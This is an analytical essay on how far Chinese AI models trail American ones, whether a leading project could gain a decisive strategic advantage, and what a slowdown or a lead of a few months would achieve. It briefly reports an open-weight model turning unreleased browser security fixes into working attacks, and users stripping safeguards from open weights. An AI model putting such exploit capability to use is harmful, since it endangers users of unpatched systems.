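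In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum participant noted that Kimi K2.6 had narrowly beaten Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index and put the gap at under two months. The releases were actually two and a half months apart. Another participant thought the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

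ChinaTalk adds two months to the public lag for this reason, which would put Chinese labs about nine months behind. The two months are a personal estimate, and the right figure varies by model. OpenAI seems to have held back its work on o1 for much longer. Epoch's index also leaves out any model without enough public test results, so a leader's best system may not appear in the comparison.

### Could a leader pull away for good?

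In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. His answer depends on how the project's lead compares with the time a system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few weeks, a project three months ahead will finish before its nearest rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through the transition at the same time.

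The atomic bomb is the usual example, and it shows how hard it is to tell when a lead is decisive. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant argued that the Americans could have used those years to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it.

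Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the same discussion that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could be decisive. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would match the output of $10 trillion in ordinary spending, still a modest fraction of the world economy. Another participant objected that a team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could, for example, overpower the major armies.

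Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could pull away even if progress is gradual. In his model, each project can use every published innovation as well as its own secret ones. If ten labs each make ten innovations a year and nine of them publish everything, after one year the secretive lab can use 100 innovations and each of the others can use 90. After two years the totals are 200 and 180. The secretive lab's lead keeps growing even though the other nine together produce nine times as many innovations.

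Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that one AI project is much easier to seal than a whole economy. He also argued that leaks will not speed up as much as research does, because people will still gossip, spy and change jobs at about the usual rate. In the simple model, D stays roughly the same while g goes up tenfold or more, so the gap in ability grows by the same factor.

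He then estimated how long a lead would have to be. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage. He also wrote that a six-month lead would be like one of 15 to 150 years, but by his own multiples it would be like one of 5 to 50. Six months would match his 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

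Critics in the comments mainly argued that a lab that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, while a lab that hoards it depends on investors. They also argued that if AI makes the economy grow very fast, investors who can afford to fund the leading project one year may be unable to the next. Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding might shrink a project's lead this way, but suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the booming economy.

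Labs' computing bills have grown so much since 2019 that the critics' argument is now more convincing for private companies. As a compromise, a lab could sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, has made that harder. It also weakens Kokotajlo's claim about leaks, because a follower can collect a new model's answers far faster than it can hire people.

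The commenters also disagreed about tacit knowledge. One doubted that a rival could learn to use the leader's stolen code skilfully in 0.3 years. Another thought that AI would speed up the learning too. Tests of AI agents so far support the second view for published methods, but nobody has run one with a frontier lab's private code.

### If the leader slows down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the AI industry to slow, or "pace", development. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

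Amodei's limit depends on how fast the follower could advance without copying. Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind, or about 9 points, and American labs cut their pace from 15 points a year to 7.5. If Chinese labs could manage 15 points a year without copying, they would catch up in 14 months and then pull ahead. If their own research adds only 5 points a year, they will keep following the Americans at the slower pace. Even if the Americans stopped completely for a year, Chinese labs would take seven months to catch up by copying, and their own research would put them only about 2 points ahead in the remaining five.

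In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that people should ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese progress into homegrown ones (China's own chips, researchers and data) and American-derived ones. The latter include smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and help from American models. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it probably matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

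The effects of a slowdown are the right thing to ask about, but the existing estimates are not enough to predict them. One estimate is that China's lag would roughly double without distillation. That measures how far behind Chinese labs would be, but predicting the effects of a slowdown requires knowing how fast they would improve on their own. A lab could be 13 months behind and still be improving by 15 points a year on its own.

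ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A follower can distill the leader's models, copy its methods and, by waiting a few months, buy the same training data and tasks for much less. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to distill, copy and buy at a discount. The article concludes that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

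How much progress a leading lab would lose depends on what it gives up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an American lab that gave up half of its compute would fall back about 3.6 months. This would be a one-time loss if its research continued at the same pace, but running fewer experiments would probably slow it. Limits on using AI to do AI research might set the lab back further, because they would slow its research directly.

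Alternatively, labs could keep developing at full speed but release each model six months later. If the public lag were seven months, this delay would make Chinese models look only a month behind, though nothing had changed inside the labs. Chinese developers would have to learn from models that were six months older, so the internal lag might grow. The policy would work much less well if one leading lab kept releasing early, and it would not prevent theft.

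It is hard to say how quickly a follower could build up its own research during a slowdown. Qian doubts that China's advantages in electricity and trained scientists would matter much in a slowdown of the likely length, because China would still lack advanced chips. A slowdown of many years would give China time to make them.

### What a few months are worth

A company may want a lead to make money, to influence how people use AI, or to have time for safety work. A lead that is long enough for one of these purposes can be far too short for another.

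China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports, although their models are only about six months behind. The difference is partly due to other factors, such as a shortage of chips to serve customers and the habit of giving models away. But a short lead can be valuable if the leader keeps renewing it. If a fifth of Anthropic's $65 billion in annual revenue came from customers who needed abilities that no rival offered, those customers would bring in $6.5 billion in six months. That is somewhat more than the minimum Anthropic spent on computing for research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026.

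The lead is worth less once an older model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, and The Decoder notes that this made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. For customers like Cursor, a leader that is six months ahead may have to compete on price.

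As long as only one lab has a model with a dangerous ability, that lab can decide who uses it and on what terms. The lab loses most of that control when someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model.

Hacking is the clearest case of why the length of a lead matters. A leader can give a new model to software companies first, so that they can repair the faults it finds. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet sent to Firefox users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A lag of four to seven months is plenty of time to update a browser, but far too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, some of which can't be updated at all. The lag is even shorter compared with the years it can take to write a law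 or agree on an international standard.

**Time for safety work.** Six months would be enough for an outside assessment like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, and for the company to fix some of the problems the assessment found. It would probably not be enough to solve a research problem that nobody knows how to approach. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", so the United States must not slow down.

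How long a company can pause alone depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which usually isn't Chinese. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that score within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. Neither could have paused for six months without falling behind the other. The American companies would have to slow down together to use their lead over China, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer consider a slowdown among American companies even without a deal with China.

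Safety researchers would also have less time than the lag suggests if research keeps accelerating. At 15 points a year, a six-month lead gives them six months to prepare for the next 7.5 points of ability, but at 30 points a year they would have only three months to prepare for the same gain.
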